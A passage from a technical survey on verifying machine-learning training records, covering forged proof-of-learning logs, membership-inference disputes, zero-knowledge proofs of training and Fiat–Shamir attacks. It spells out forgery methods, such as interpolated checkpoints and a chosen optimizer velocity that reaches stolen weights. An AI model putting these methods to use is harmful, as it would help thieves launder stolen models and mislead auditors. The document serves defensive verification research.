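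Anyone who had kept the old model could expose some false claims of retraining by checking whether the supposedly retrained model had identical weights, which honest retraining would almost never produce. This check wouldn't expose a developer who denies ever having used the example, because that developer doesn't claim to have retrained the model.

### Disputing a membership test

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a model's training data contained a given example, for instance by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used forged training records to contest such findings in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* A developer accused of training on an example responds with a forged record in which training reaches almost the same model without it.

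They wanted a record ready for every training example, with that example left out, so they reused the forged batches. At each step, they split the dataset into a few parts and searched for one substitute batch per part that contained none of that part's examples. They then used that batch for every example in the part. They also made single records that left out ten or more examples at once. For 50,000 examples, 200 candidates, five parts and groups of ten, this takes 6,000 gradient computations per training step instead of 10 million.

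The experiments used LeNet5 on MNIST and two larger networks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5 million and 5.75 million weights. Kong and colleagues report valid forged records for at least 98.8% of the MNIST images and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. They tested validity by checking that the model produced by the forged record had weights close to the original model's, and that membership attacks gave the same answer for both. This is evidence that the attacks can't distinguish the two models, but not that the forged steps would pass a tolerance set just above the hardware noise in honest training.

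The method fails for unusual examples. In logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights, the gradient for an example x with label y is

(predicted probability − y) × x

The gradient from a single example x always points along x or directly away from it. If x contains a feature that no other example has, no other single example can produce the same gradient. Kong and colleagues prove this for batches of one and expect the gradients of outliers to be similarly hard to reproduce in larger networks.

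### Forged errors against honest ones

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, researchers at IBM and Trinity College Dublin measured how much error a verifier needs to allow. They recomputed individual training steps ten times on four small networks and recorded the largest distance from the logged weights. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, it was at most about 10^−6. The two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, gave larger errors:

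| Training data | Weights in the network | Largest honest error, float16 | Largest honest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records (Adult) | 1,601 | 0.000004 | 0.00012 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 61,706 | 0.000009 | 0.000066 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 657,758 | 0.000047 | not reported |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5,742,986 | 0.000074 | 0.0006 |

They then ran the known forging attacks on the same networks. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest training in 32-bit and float16, and about 100 times in bfloat16.

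Replacing a single example was easier, but the error was still about ten times the honest error in some steps and nearly 100,000 times in others. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than honest noise. The error tended to be small when the model already had a low loss on the example, because such an example contributes little to the average gradient. But an example appears in every epoch, so the forger also has to replace it in the early ones, when its loss is usually high and replacing it is hardest.

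The researchers conclude that a well-informed verifier can detect the existing attacks, but the verifier must know the honest error, which varies with the hardware. For LeNet5 with deterministic settings, the error was zero on the same GPU model but about 10^−6 between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. A verifier who has to allow for that difference would also accept the best forgeries that Thudi and colleagues reported. Honest noise can be far larger. The single-step error that Jia and colleagues measured for ResNet-20 corresponds to a distance of about 0.07, and many forged batches could probably pass on a network that noisy.

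### Checking with no tolerance

All these attacks are approximate, so a verifier who can reproduce each training step exactly will reject them. Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact reproduction across three GPU models, and cryptographic training proofs use exact arithmetic, so they don't have to accept approximate matches. But if two batches give identical updates, as the batch of A and B and the batch of C and D do in the example, both produce the logged weights, and a verifier can't tell by recomputing the step which one the developer used.

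*Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) gives a test that can prove a training step has no exact collision. The test converts the gradients to a fixed precision and takes the last binary digit of each number. The step is unforgeable if the table of these digits has full rank.

A parity argument shows why full rank rules out collisions. Fixed-precision gradients can be treated as whole numbers. If two different batches of the same size have the same average gradient, their gradients also have the same sum. Removing the examples they share leaves two sets whose gradients still have equal sums. For every weight, the last digits of all the gradients in these two sets must then add up to an even number. Full rank means that no group of examples has this property.

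At 26-bit precision, all 55 checkpoints that Baluta tested were unforgeable: 25 from LeNet5, 25 from a small ResNet and five from a small VGG network. The test took about 21 minutes per checkpoint on average for networks with millions of weights. The results are proofs, but only for those checkpoints and datasets. They don't rule out substitutes from outside the dataset or a different sequence of checkpoints that ends in the same model.

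An approximate forgery would be easy to spot if the verifier kept training from the recomputed weights instead of returning to the logged ones. But an honest step would also look forged if the verifier's hardware added numbers in a different order from the prover's, since Baluta found that differences of 10^−14 made runs diverge within five epochs.

### How rare exact collisions are

A rough count suggests that two ordinary batches hardly ever produce exactly the same update by chance. There are about 10^320 ways to choose 100 images from MNIST. LeNet5 has 61,706 weights, so at 26 bits per weight there are about 10^483,000 possible updates. Possible updates therefore vastly outnumber batches, although real updates are not spread evenly among them.

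A forger who can invent images has far more batches to choose from. But *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* proves that, for fully connected networks, two different examples can never give the same gradient when the batch size is one. In a one-layer network, for example, the gradient for the weights is the input multiplied by the gradient for the biases (the constants added to the layer's outputs), so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input.

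Averaging removes this protection. Let d be the number of pixels per image, b the batch size and d₁ the number of units in the first layer. If

d × b > d₁ × (d + b)

then there are infinitely many ways to alter the images without changing the batch's gradient. The left side counts the pixels that the forger can adjust. The right side counts the conditions that keep the first layer's outputs and its gradient the same. For MNIST and a first layer of 100 units, a batch of 115 images is enough.

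The researchers constructed such a batch of 32 images for a network with eight hidden units, with an error of about 10^−7. But the solutions generally contain pixel values that no real image file could have. Finding a batch whose pixel values are all whole numbers from 0 to 255 is much harder, and the researchers conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible, though nobody has proved this.

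Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how quickly near matches become rarer as the tolerance ε shrinks. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of possible examples whose gradients match a given one to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of input values, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the example barely affects its gradient. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance reduces this bound by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. A random example is therefore very unlikely to match. The authors infer that a forger would need strange data that statistical tests could detect, but this holds only when the tolerance is small. At looser tolerances, Thudi and colleagues found substitutes among ordinary training images. Even when the volume is small, a deliberate search might still find a match.

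### Committing to the data before training

A developer who commits to the dataset before training can't substitute outside data later, but could still search the committed dataset for suitable batches. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, point out that even a cryptographic proof of retraining allows this if the trainer chooses the batches. They propose selecting the batches with a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number and a proof that the trainer calculated it correctly.

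The seed rule from Choi and colleagues also removes this choice, since the genuine checkpoints no longer fit the data if the developer replaces even one example after training. A developer could still commit to an innocent dataset and secretly train on something else. But the rule would permit only one batch at each step, and that batch would have to reproduce the update from the secret batch. With exact checking, the two updates would have to be identical at every step where the batches differed.

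Duplicates are the obvious exception. Suppose two people contribute the same photograph and one of them withdraws it. The remaining copy has exactly the same gradient, so retraining without the withdrawn copy can preserve the photograph's influence however the batches are chosen. Wang and colleagues propose that the trainer prove how closely each selected example's update resembles the deleted example's, and flag any that are too similar. The flag reveals the remaining copy, but the record is accurate, and someone still has to decide whether the developer may keep using the other person's copy.

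## What does a cryptographic proof of one training stage rule out?

A cryptographic stage proof turns every operation of a training stage into an equation between whole numbers. The verifier uses a few random numbers to check all the equations at once. A false step has almost no chance of passing, however small the error or wherever it occurs in the run. But the guarantee applies only to the arithmetic in the equations, and GPUs normally train models with different arithmetic.

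### From a training step to equations

Many proof systems need the statement written as an arithmetic circuit. This is a network of basic operations on elements of a finite field, and the statement is true if some witness makes every output zero (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*). The field usually consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime and results wrap around at p. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a field with about 2^254 elements. Addition in a field is exact, so the order of the terms doesn't affect the result, unlike on a GPU.

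Weights and data contain fractions, so the prover multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds them to whole numbers. This is called fixed-point arithmetic. At a scale of 1,000, for example, 1.234 becomes 1,234 and 0.567 becomes 567. Their product is 699,678, which is at a scale of one million, so the prover has to divide it by 1,000 and round again. The field has no rounding operation. Instead, the prover supplies a rounded result q and a remainder r that satisfy

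699,678 = 1,000 × q + r, with −500 ≤ r < 500

The only solution is q = 700 and r = −322. Rounding loses some accuracy, but the prover cannot choose the result. Liao and colleagues use this method to round the inputs of activation functions, the nonlinear functions between a network's matrix multiplications.

The activation functions themselves need further equations. ReLU, a common one, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the method of Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, the prover supplies the absolute value Z′ of each input Z and a number S, which is 1 if Z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then cover the forward and backward passes:

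Z = Z′ × (2S − 1)

A = Z′ × S

G_Z = G_A × S

Here A is the output, G_A is the gradient with respect to the output, and G_Z is the gradient with respect to the input. If Z is −3, then Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so A and G_Z are both zero. The proof must also show that S is 0 or 1 and that Z′ is not negative.

For smoother functions, Liao and colleagues use public tables with 2^16 entries. A lookup argument proves that every input-output pair in the computation appears in the tables.

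These pieces are enough for a whole training step. The forward pass consists of matrix multiplications and activation functions, and the backward pass uses the same kinds of operation to compute the gradient. The update adds one equation for each weight:

new weight − old weight + round(η × gradient) = 0

### How a few random numbers check billions of equations

Suppose the prover writes all N equations with zero on the right, and call the left sides e_1 to e_N. The verifier picks a random field element r, and the prover has to show that

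e_1 + e_2·r + e_3·r² + … + e_N·r^(N−1) = 0

If all the equations hold, this is true for every r. If any equation is false, the left side is a nonzero polynomial with at most N − 1 roots, so at most N − 1 of the 2^254 possible values of r would hide the error. The ResNet-20 run from the 2021 paper has about 21 billion update equations (78,000 steps times 270,000 weights), so the chance of missing a false one would be below 10^−66.

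In random re-execution, a false interval affects only itself. In the polynomial, one false equation changes the result at almost every r.

The prover must commit to the weights, data and intermediate values before learning r. Otherwise, it could choose errors that cancel out at that r.

Adding up 21 billion terms would be too much work for the verifier, so proof systems use the sumcheck protocol. For a sum of 2^20 terms, about a million, it takes 20 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial. The verifier checks it against the previous one and replies with a random number. After the last round, the verifier only needs the value of one polynomial at one random point, which the prover reveals by opening a commitment. The protocol suits matrix multiplications well because they consist of sums.

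### What soundness promises

Liao and colleagues bound the probability that a false computation passes by

m·d/|F| + C/|F| + ε

where m is the number of sumcheck rounds, d the highest degree of any variable, C the number of table lookups, |F| the size of the field and ε the probability that the prover breaks the commitments. The first two terms are tiny. Even with a billion lookups per operation and a trillion operations, they would add up to less than 10^−50.

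The last term depends on the assumption that nobody can compute discrete logarithms in a certain mathematical group. The commitments in both *zkLoRA* and *zkDL* are secure only if this holds. Cryptographers believe the computation is infeasible for ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could do it.

Soundness alone would guarantee little about hidden weights. Sun and colleagues use Pedersen commitments, which hide their contents perfectly. For any weights, some random number would produce the same commitment, although nobody can find it. Suitable weights therefore exist behind any c1 and c2, so proving that they exist rules nothing out.

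Knowledge soundness requires that an algorithm could extract the weights, the data and the random numbers from any prover with more than a negligible chance of passing verification. A successful prover must therefore actually have a starting model and a dataset from which the published training procedure produces the final model.

### Kaizen: one proof for any number of steps

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which proves that a model was trained by mini-batch gradient descent. The prover commits to the dataset and the model, then repeats a cycle for each training step.

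The cycle starts with a proof of the step itself, based on GKR, a method named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR arranges the equations in layers, with the inputs at one end and the result at the other. The prover uses sumcheck to reduce a claim about the result to a claim about the layer before, and repeats this until only claims about the inputs remain. The verifier can check those against the commitments.

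Proving each step separately would take 1,000 proofs for a run of 1,000 steps. Kaizen avoids this by recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can turn it into equations and prove that the check succeeds. The proof after step 2 covers step 2 and the successful check of step 1's proof. Each later proof likewise covers its own step and the successful check of the previous proof. The latest proof therefore covers the entire run so far, and the prover can discard the earlier ones.

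After each step, the prover has a commitment to the current model and a 1.36 MB proof that a verifier can check in 103 milliseconds. Neither figure grows with the number of steps, and the prover doesn't have to fix that number in advance. With naive recursion, the prover would spend a lot of time proving that earlier commitments open correctly, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed commitments whose openings can be combined. Their method was 43 times as fast as generic recursive proofs and used at most 1/224 of the memory.

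Proving is still very slow. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights in this version, proving one training step on 16 images took 22 minutes. One pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would take 3,125 steps, or about 48 days, and 200 passes would take 26 years. Liang and colleagues give a lower figure for Kaizen, about 15 minutes per step. At that rate, 200 passes would take 18 years.

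### Faster steps and larger models

The earlier *zkDL* also proved training steps for a network with 10 million weights in less than a second per batch of 64 images. At that rate, proving 200 passes through CIFAR-10 would take less than two days.

Much of this speed comes from proving many operations at once. The prover commits to the values before and after every activation function, which cuts the computation into independent pieces. It can then stack matrix multiplications from different layers and training steps and prove them all with a single sumcheck. The program also runs on a GPU. The two timings are not directly comparable, because Kaizen's is for a convolutional network, which uses each weight many times per image, and it also includes the work of folding all earlier steps into one short proof.

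*zkLoRA*, later renamed VeriLoRA, extends such proofs to language models. It covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. Training changes only A and B, which together contain about 65,000 weights when their inner width is 8. The prover still has to prove the forward pass through the full model and the backward pass to each pair of small matrices.

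| System | Weights that the step trains | Examples per step | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | All 10 million | 16 | 22 minutes |
| zkDL | All 10 million | 64 | Under 1 second |
| zkLoRA | Small matrices added to models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 1 | 2 to 4 minutes |

Liao and colleagues took another 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the values, and verification took less than four seconds. They proved steps separately without folding them into one proof, so a whole run produces a set of proofs.

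The largest model for which anyone had proved a training step by late 2026 appears to have 13 billion weights, and that was a LoRA step on a single example. The networks used in proofs of training that changes every weight are roughly a thousand times smaller. Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out that proving every iteration makes the prover's work grow in proportion to the length of the run. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques, so their system proves only the finished model's performance. Proving the main operations of such a performance test took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

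### Why interpolated checkpoints fail

The infinitesimal update attack succeeded because a verifier with a tolerance couldn't distinguish a small false step from no step. A cryptographic proof checks exact equations, which even a small false step would violate.

One forged ResNet-20 record has 780 intervals and a learning rate of one millionth. Its random start is about 71 away from the stolen weights, so a typical weight has to change by 0.137 in total. If the proof stores weights with 16 binary places, the smallest possible change is 1/65,536. A typical weight then moves about 9,000 of these units in total, or 11 to 12 per interval.

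A typical gradient entry is about 0.015, and multiplying it by one millionth gives about a thousandth of a unit, which rounds to zero. The weight should therefore stay the same through all 100 steps of the interval, so the equations cannot all hold if the final weight is 12 units higher.

Smaller gaps don't help the forger. A weight cannot move by less than one unit, and even a one-unit move violates the equations if they give zero.

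The blindfold top-Q attack also fails, because it relied on false intervals that nobody would recompute, and the proof covers every interval. Joining two honest runs, which leaves only one false step, fails for the same reason, as does changing a few weights in one step to plant a backdoor. Random re-execution handled these cases worst.

### The proved arithmetic has to be the training arithmetic

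Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that existing systems prove a different computation from the one GPUs perform. GPUs train with floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors depend on the size of the number, while the proofs use fixed-point numbers. They consider this mismatch acceptable for proving a model's answers but not for proving that a particular training run took place.

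A developer can answer the objection by training in the proof's own arithmetic and releasing the resulting weights unchanged. Numbers below 256 with 16 binary places fit into the ordinary 32-bit floating-point format without rounding, so standard software could still run the model. But the developer could not use fast floating-point hardware during training.

Alternatively, the developer could train on GPUs as usual and repeat the run in fixed-point arithmetic for the proof. But the second run rounds differently and can end far from the first, so the proof would be valid, but for a model that nobody uses. To prove something about the GPU model, the developer would have to start each proved step from the GPU's weights and ask the verifier to accept any difference at the end that falls within a small tolerance.

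How small would it have to be? Suppose the verifier accepts a distance of up to μ at each step. A forger can set the learning rate close to zero and use the entire margin to move towards the stolen weights. After T steps, this covers a distance of μ × T, so interpolation works whenever

μ × T ≥ D

where D is the distance to the stolen weights. With D = 71.4 and 78,000 steps, the forger needs a margin of only about 0.0009 per step, or 0.0000018 for a typical weight. The table compares this with some margins that a verifier might consider reasonable. For the number formats, the margin is the gap between neighbouring numbers for a weight of about 0.1.

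| Margin per weight at each step | Size | Steps needed to move a typical weight by 0.137 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit in bfloat16 | 0.00049 | 280 |
| Single-step error measured for ResNet-20 in 2021 | 0.00014 | 1,000 |
| One unit in float16 | 0.000061 | 2,250 |
| Break-even for a run of 78,000 steps | 0.0000018 | 78,000 |
| One unit in 32-bit floating point | 0.0000000075 | 18 million |

A margin that covers 16-bit rounding therefore makes interpolation possible again. A margin of one unit of 32-bit rounding would be safe for a run of this length, but many rounding errors accumulate in a training step, so the honest difference can be much larger. Forging a longer run requires a smaller margin, so if the prover may choose the number of steps, any margin that lets a weight move is in principle enough for a forgery.

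A margin proportional to the update would stop the version with a tiny learning rate, but not small pushes added to genuine steps. If each step has a length of roughly 0.8, as estimated earlier, the margin would have to be below about 0.1% of each step to keep the total push under 71.4.

Such a forgery would save very little computation, since the forger would still have to prove every false step, and proving takes far longer than training. The scheme could therefore meet the 2021 condition that forging must take at least as much computation as training, even though the proved history was false. A chain of stage proofs is supposed to document what happened, so for this purpose a forgery is just as bad if it takes a lot of computation.

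### Proofs with approximate arithmetic

In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026), Das, Gupta and colleagues designed a version of GKR in which both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. An honest prover passes if the claimed output is within Δ₀ of the exact result, and any prover fails with high probability if the error exceeds a larger threshold, Δ. They warn that a malicious prover can exploit the permitted error in every check. To prevent these errors from accumulating, they set the threshold for each check by working backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every later check.

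This controls the errors within one proof, but training takes many steps. If each step had its own proof, a forger could gain up to Δ per step, and the calculation above would apply with μ = Δ. A single proof for the whole stage would limit the total error to Δ. However, an honest GPU run would then have to end within Δ₀ of the exact result, which is unrealistic for a long run whose rounding errors grow. The number of digits Das and colleagues need also grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth, which increases with every training step.

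Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take the opposite approach by proposing to prove the GPU's floating-point operations exactly. Under their proposal, the trainer commits to the architecture, dataset and starting weights, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor then challenges some steps, and the trainer reruns them on GPUs and proves that sampled operations are correct and match the published hashes.

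This requires training that is reproducible to the last bit, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. For a model with 405 billion parameters, they estimate the measures would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs. They list thirteen open problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years.

The design removes the rounding margin but again leaves some steps unchecked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the PCP theorem, which says that a verifier can check a long proof by reading it at a few random places. But the theorem requires a special redundant encoding, in which a single error shows up almost everywhere. Hashes of ordinary intermediate results lack this redundancy, so an auditor who samples steps can easily miss a single false one, as in random re-execution.

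A developer currently has to choose between fixed-point systems, which cover every operation of a computation that differs from a normal GPU run, and the floating-point proposal, which covers only a sample of the operations in a normal GPU run.

### Mistakes in the circuit and the setup

A proof guarantees only that the equations the programmer wrote down hold, and a missing or loose equation gives the prover freedom that the verifier may not notice. In the rounding example, suppose the programmer mistakenly allows remainders from −1,000 to 999. Then q = 700 passes, but so does q = 699 with a remainder of 678. The prover has a similar choice in every rounding operation, so the mistake has the same effect as a margin of one unit.

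Such a gap can easily arise in softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities. Liao and colleagues list three conditions for proving softmax, covering how numbers are split into digits, how exponentials are looked up and how the results are multiplied. None requires the probabilities to add up to one. The prover supplies the number that normalises the row, so unless the software checks the total somewhere else, a prover could scale all the probabilities up or down. This check would need its own small margin, because the total is rarely exactly one after rounding.

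The verifier also has to know that the circuit describes the promised training. In the general scheme of Peng and colleagues, a setup procedure turns a circuit into two public keys, one for proving and one for verifying. A valid proof under another circuit's key doesn't show that the promised training took place. In some proof systems, the setup also uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs.

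Pedersen commitments don't need such a secret, but their public parameters must have no known relation to each other. A commitment to a single weight w is g^w × h^r, where g and h are public and r is random. If the prover knew a number x with g = h^x, then w + 1 and r − x would give the same commitment as w and r, and the prover could open it to any weight. The parties therefore have to generate g and h so that nobody knows x.

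### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

The protocols described so far need a verifier who sends random numbers during the proof. The Fiat–Shamir transform, which *zkLoRA* uses, removes this need. The prover computes each random number as a hash of the statement and all earlier messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later. The software has to hash the whole statement and every earlier message. If it leaves out part of the statement, for example, a prover can change that part without affecting the random numbers.

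The security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are random. Researchers had long known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol based on GKR.

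The attack uses a circuit that computes the hash function itself. The circuit can therefore calculate the random number r first, then produce an output whose errors cancel out at that r. For every hash function, an attacker can construct a circuit for which a false statement passes. An attacker can also take any circuit and build another that computes the same function but accepts a false proof.

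The main attack requires the attacker to choose the circuit after the hash function is known. An ordinary training circuit multiplies matrices and updates weights, which doesn't require computing that hash. Nobody appears to have forged a proof of training this way. The attack would be more concerning if the developer could supply the circuit, because testing the circuit on examples would not reveal the problem. The verifier should therefore write the circuit or generate it from a simple public description of the training, much as Baker and colleagues restrict the training code for re-execution.

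Experts disagree about how worrying the result is. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds it exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), stresses that idealised models can give people confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, are working on a version that would stay secure when the attacker knows the hash function's code.

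A regulator could avoid the problem by taking part in the protocol and sending its own random numbers. The proof would then convince only the regulator, since an outsider couldn't tell whether the regulator had given the developer the numbers in advance. Recursive systems such as Kaizen can't do this, because each proof has to be complete before the next one can cover it. Their circuits also have to contain the verifier's check, normally including the hash function, so they resemble the attack circuit more than a plain training circuit does. The argument that a natural circuit would never compute the hash therefore doesn't apply to them, though this doesn't mean that the attack works on them.

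## What can go wrong where one stage's proof meets the next?

Developers usually start training from weights that already work well on another dataset rather than from random weights. Jia and colleagues call this a warm start. Their scheme therefore had to specify where such weights may come from, and their rule creates a chain of training records.

### The chain of trust

Suppose a thief steals a finished model and trains it for a few more steps. Those steps are genuine, so their record passes re-execution. The thief then claims that the stolen weights at the start of the record were an extraordinarily good random draw, which Jia and colleagues call a lucky initialisation.

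The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test stops a prover from claiming that trained weights are a random start. A prover who admits to starting from trained weights has to supply a previously published record for them. If that record also begins with trained weights, it needs an earlier record of its own, and so on back to a random start, forming a chain of trust. The verifier keeps a list of the records that have passed, so a popular base model needs checking only once.

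The chain passes if every record in it passes. With P_i for the probability that the verifier accepts record number i, the 2021 rule is

P(chain) = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_R

Ten records that each pass with probability 0.99 give 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

The formula treats the outcomes as independent, but honest failures may have a common cause, such as a verifier whose GPUs round differently from the provers'. This matters little in the example, because with ten failure probabilities of 1%, the chance of any failure is at most 10%. The chain therefore passes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99 however the failures are related.

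### What the product measures

A chain's probability of passing is the product of its records' probabilities, so it falls as the chain gets longer. Jia and colleagues list this among the scheme's limitations because it rules out very long chains unless each record is almost certain to pass. It also reduces completeness, the rate at which the verifier accepts honest provers. To accept 99% of honest ten-stage chains, the verifier has to accept about 99.9% of honest records. The obvious way to do that is to loosen the tolerance δ, which also makes forgery easier.

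A long chain of proofs isn't necessarily hard to forge, because a single false stage is enough to give a model a false history, and all the others can be genuine. If each forged record has a one-in-ten chance of passing, a forger who had to fake ten stages would succeed once in ten billion attempts, but a forger who fakes only one would succeed once in ten.

An interpolated record passes a fixed tolerance almost every time, because its errors are smaller than those of an honest record. The table compares honest chains with chains that contain one interpolated record, assuming that each honest record passes with probability 0.99.

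| Stages in the chain | All stages genuine | One stage interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 37.0% |

The forged chain passes slightly more often than the honest one. The forger can also choose which stage to fake, so the chain is only as secure as its weakest stage. Once a forged record is on the verifier's list, nobody checks it again.

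### A three-stage chain with a false middle

Consider a forger who has stolen the weights W* of a ResNet-20 model and wants to present a model derived from them as the product of legitimate training. The forger builds this chain:

1. The base stage is an honest record from random weights W0 to a trained model W1. It can be anyone's published record for a model with the same architecture.
2. The middle stage is an interpolated record from W1 to W*, presented as fine-tuning.
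3. The last stage is one epoch of genuine training from W* to a slightly different model, W3.

Suppose W1 and W* are about 71 apart, like any two unrelated ResNet-20 models, and the tolerance is again 0.57. If the forger divides the line from W1 to W* into 250 equal gaps, each is about 0.29, half the tolerance. With a learning rate close to zero, every interval passes. The forger only has to train for the last epoch, which takes 390 steps, compared with 78,000 for the full run.

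The initialisation test does not apply to the middle stage, because the forger supplies a genuine record for W1. The test wouldn't help anyway, since W1 is a trained model and would fail it even if the fine-tuning was honest. The forger therefore doesn't need random weights that resemble the stolen ones. The seed rule that Choi and colleagues proposed is also less effective, because in a warm start the seed can fix the order of the data but not the starting weights.

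The length of the move looks suspicious. Fang and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 norm of 55.5 for trained ResNet-20 weights, so setting every weight to zero would move them a shorter distance than this "fine-tuning" does. A verifier could limit how far a stage may move the weights, but the forger could then spread the move over several stages. Combining a relative tolerance with random draws would be more effective, because every interval in the middle stage is false.

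The verifier has to sample intervals from each stage separately. Suppose base training takes a million steps and fine-tuning takes a thousand. If the verifier draws 29 intervals uniformly at random from the whole chain, there is a 97% chance that none comes from the fine-tuning stage. If all the intervals in that stage were false, one draw from it would expose it.

The genuine last stage makes the forgery harder to notice. A verifier who examines only the newest record finds real training, with plausible losses and updates. Other developers may unknowingly build on W3 and publish honest records, so that more genuine stages depend on the forged one.

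The last stage also weakens the protection that timestamps give, because they block only later records that end in exactly the owner's weights. This chain ends in W3, which matches nothing the owner published, so the verifier has to compare the end of every stage with earlier records to find the theft. A forger who can produce a false middle stage defeats the chain of trust, which Jia and colleagues had said would extend the owner's protection to models trained from the owner's weights.

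### Joins that only nearly match

The forged chain has no gap at its joins. A careless verifier would make things even easier for the forger.

In the 2021 pseudocode, the function that checks the earlier record receives that record but not the new starting weights. The text makes clear that the record must belong to those weights, but a programmer who followed the pseudocode literally could accept a valid record for some other model. A forger could then put the whole jump to W* between two genuine records. Top-Q checking would miss the jump because it measures distances only between neighbouring checkpoints in the same record.

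A verifier who compares the weights on either side of a join might allow a small difference, as the check within a stage does. Noise doesn't justify this, because the last checkpoint of one record and the first checkpoint of the next are both logged, so an honest prover can log identical numbers. Jia and colleagues decided against hashing checkpoints because the verifier's recomputed weights would hash differently from the logged ones. That objection applies within a stage but not at a join, where the verifier has nothing to recompute.

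A change of number format is a more understandable reason for a mismatch. For instance, the 2021 prover saves 32-bit weights as 16-bit numbers. If the next record starts from the original 32-bit weights, the two checkpoints differ slightly. But rounding a number to a given format has only one correct result, so the verifier can apply the same conversion and still require equality.

If the verifier instead accepts any distance up to δ, the forger can move the model by that much at every join without supplying data or settings to explain the change. After R joins, these moves can add up to R × δ. With δ at 0.57, about 125 joins would be enough to reach an unrelated ResNet-20 model. Few models go through that many stages, but a service that recorded a new stage every day would do so in about four months. A small edit to plant a backdoor might need only one join.

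### Segments from different runs

The same problem can arise inside a stage when the verifier checks segments separately. *SciCheck* acknowledges that its protocol doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model. A scientist could therefore train one model honestly, commit to its segments and submit a different model.

Random checks cannot catch this, however many segments the verifier draws, because every segment is real.

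The repair that *SciCheck* proposes needs only the committed hashes. The verifier compares the hash of the weights at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next, and compares the final hash with that of the submitted model. Training the image classifier in the paper's experiments took 83 segments, so the check would take 83 comparisons and no training. The paper leaves this check to a full implementation.

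If the hashes are linked, a scientist who submits another model's weights has to include at least one false segment leading to those weights, but checking a few segments at random can easily miss it.

### The optimizer state has to match too

Comparing only the weights leaves another gap. In one common optimizer, the state is a running sum of gradients called the velocity, and each step computes

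new velocity = μ × old velocity + gradient

new weights = old weights − η × new velocity

where μ is a constant such as 0.9. Suppose a stage has to start from W1 but may start with any velocity. A forger can compute the gradient at W1 and then choose

old velocity = ((W1 − W*) / η − gradient) / μ

Substituting this into the two equations gives new weights equal to W*, so a single step reaches W* while following the published update rule exactly. Recomputing the step would reveal no error, even with zero tolerance. A cryptographic proof would also pass if its statement did not constrain the starting velocity.

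In *SciCheck*, a segment's starting checkpoint includes the optimizer state, but its ending checkpoint contains only the weights. The proposed hash comparison would therefore not check the optimizer state at the start of each segment. The experiments used Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients in that state, so a forger could probably exploit this gap.

The remedy is to require a stage that resumes an earlier run to take over that run's optimizer state, and a stage that starts afresh to begin with a published value, normally zero. Liu and Sharma's log includes fingerprints of the optimizer state, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proves that the state changes consistently from step to step.

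### Joining proofs with commitments

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, reviewed cryptographic proofs for data preparation, training, evaluation, use and unlearning. They found that few systems connect the output of one step to the input of the next. They advise against a single large proof of the whole pipeline, because developers would have to redesign it for different models and data formats and prove the training again every time someone used the model. They suggest instead that each proof take the previous step's commitments as input and produce commitments for the next.

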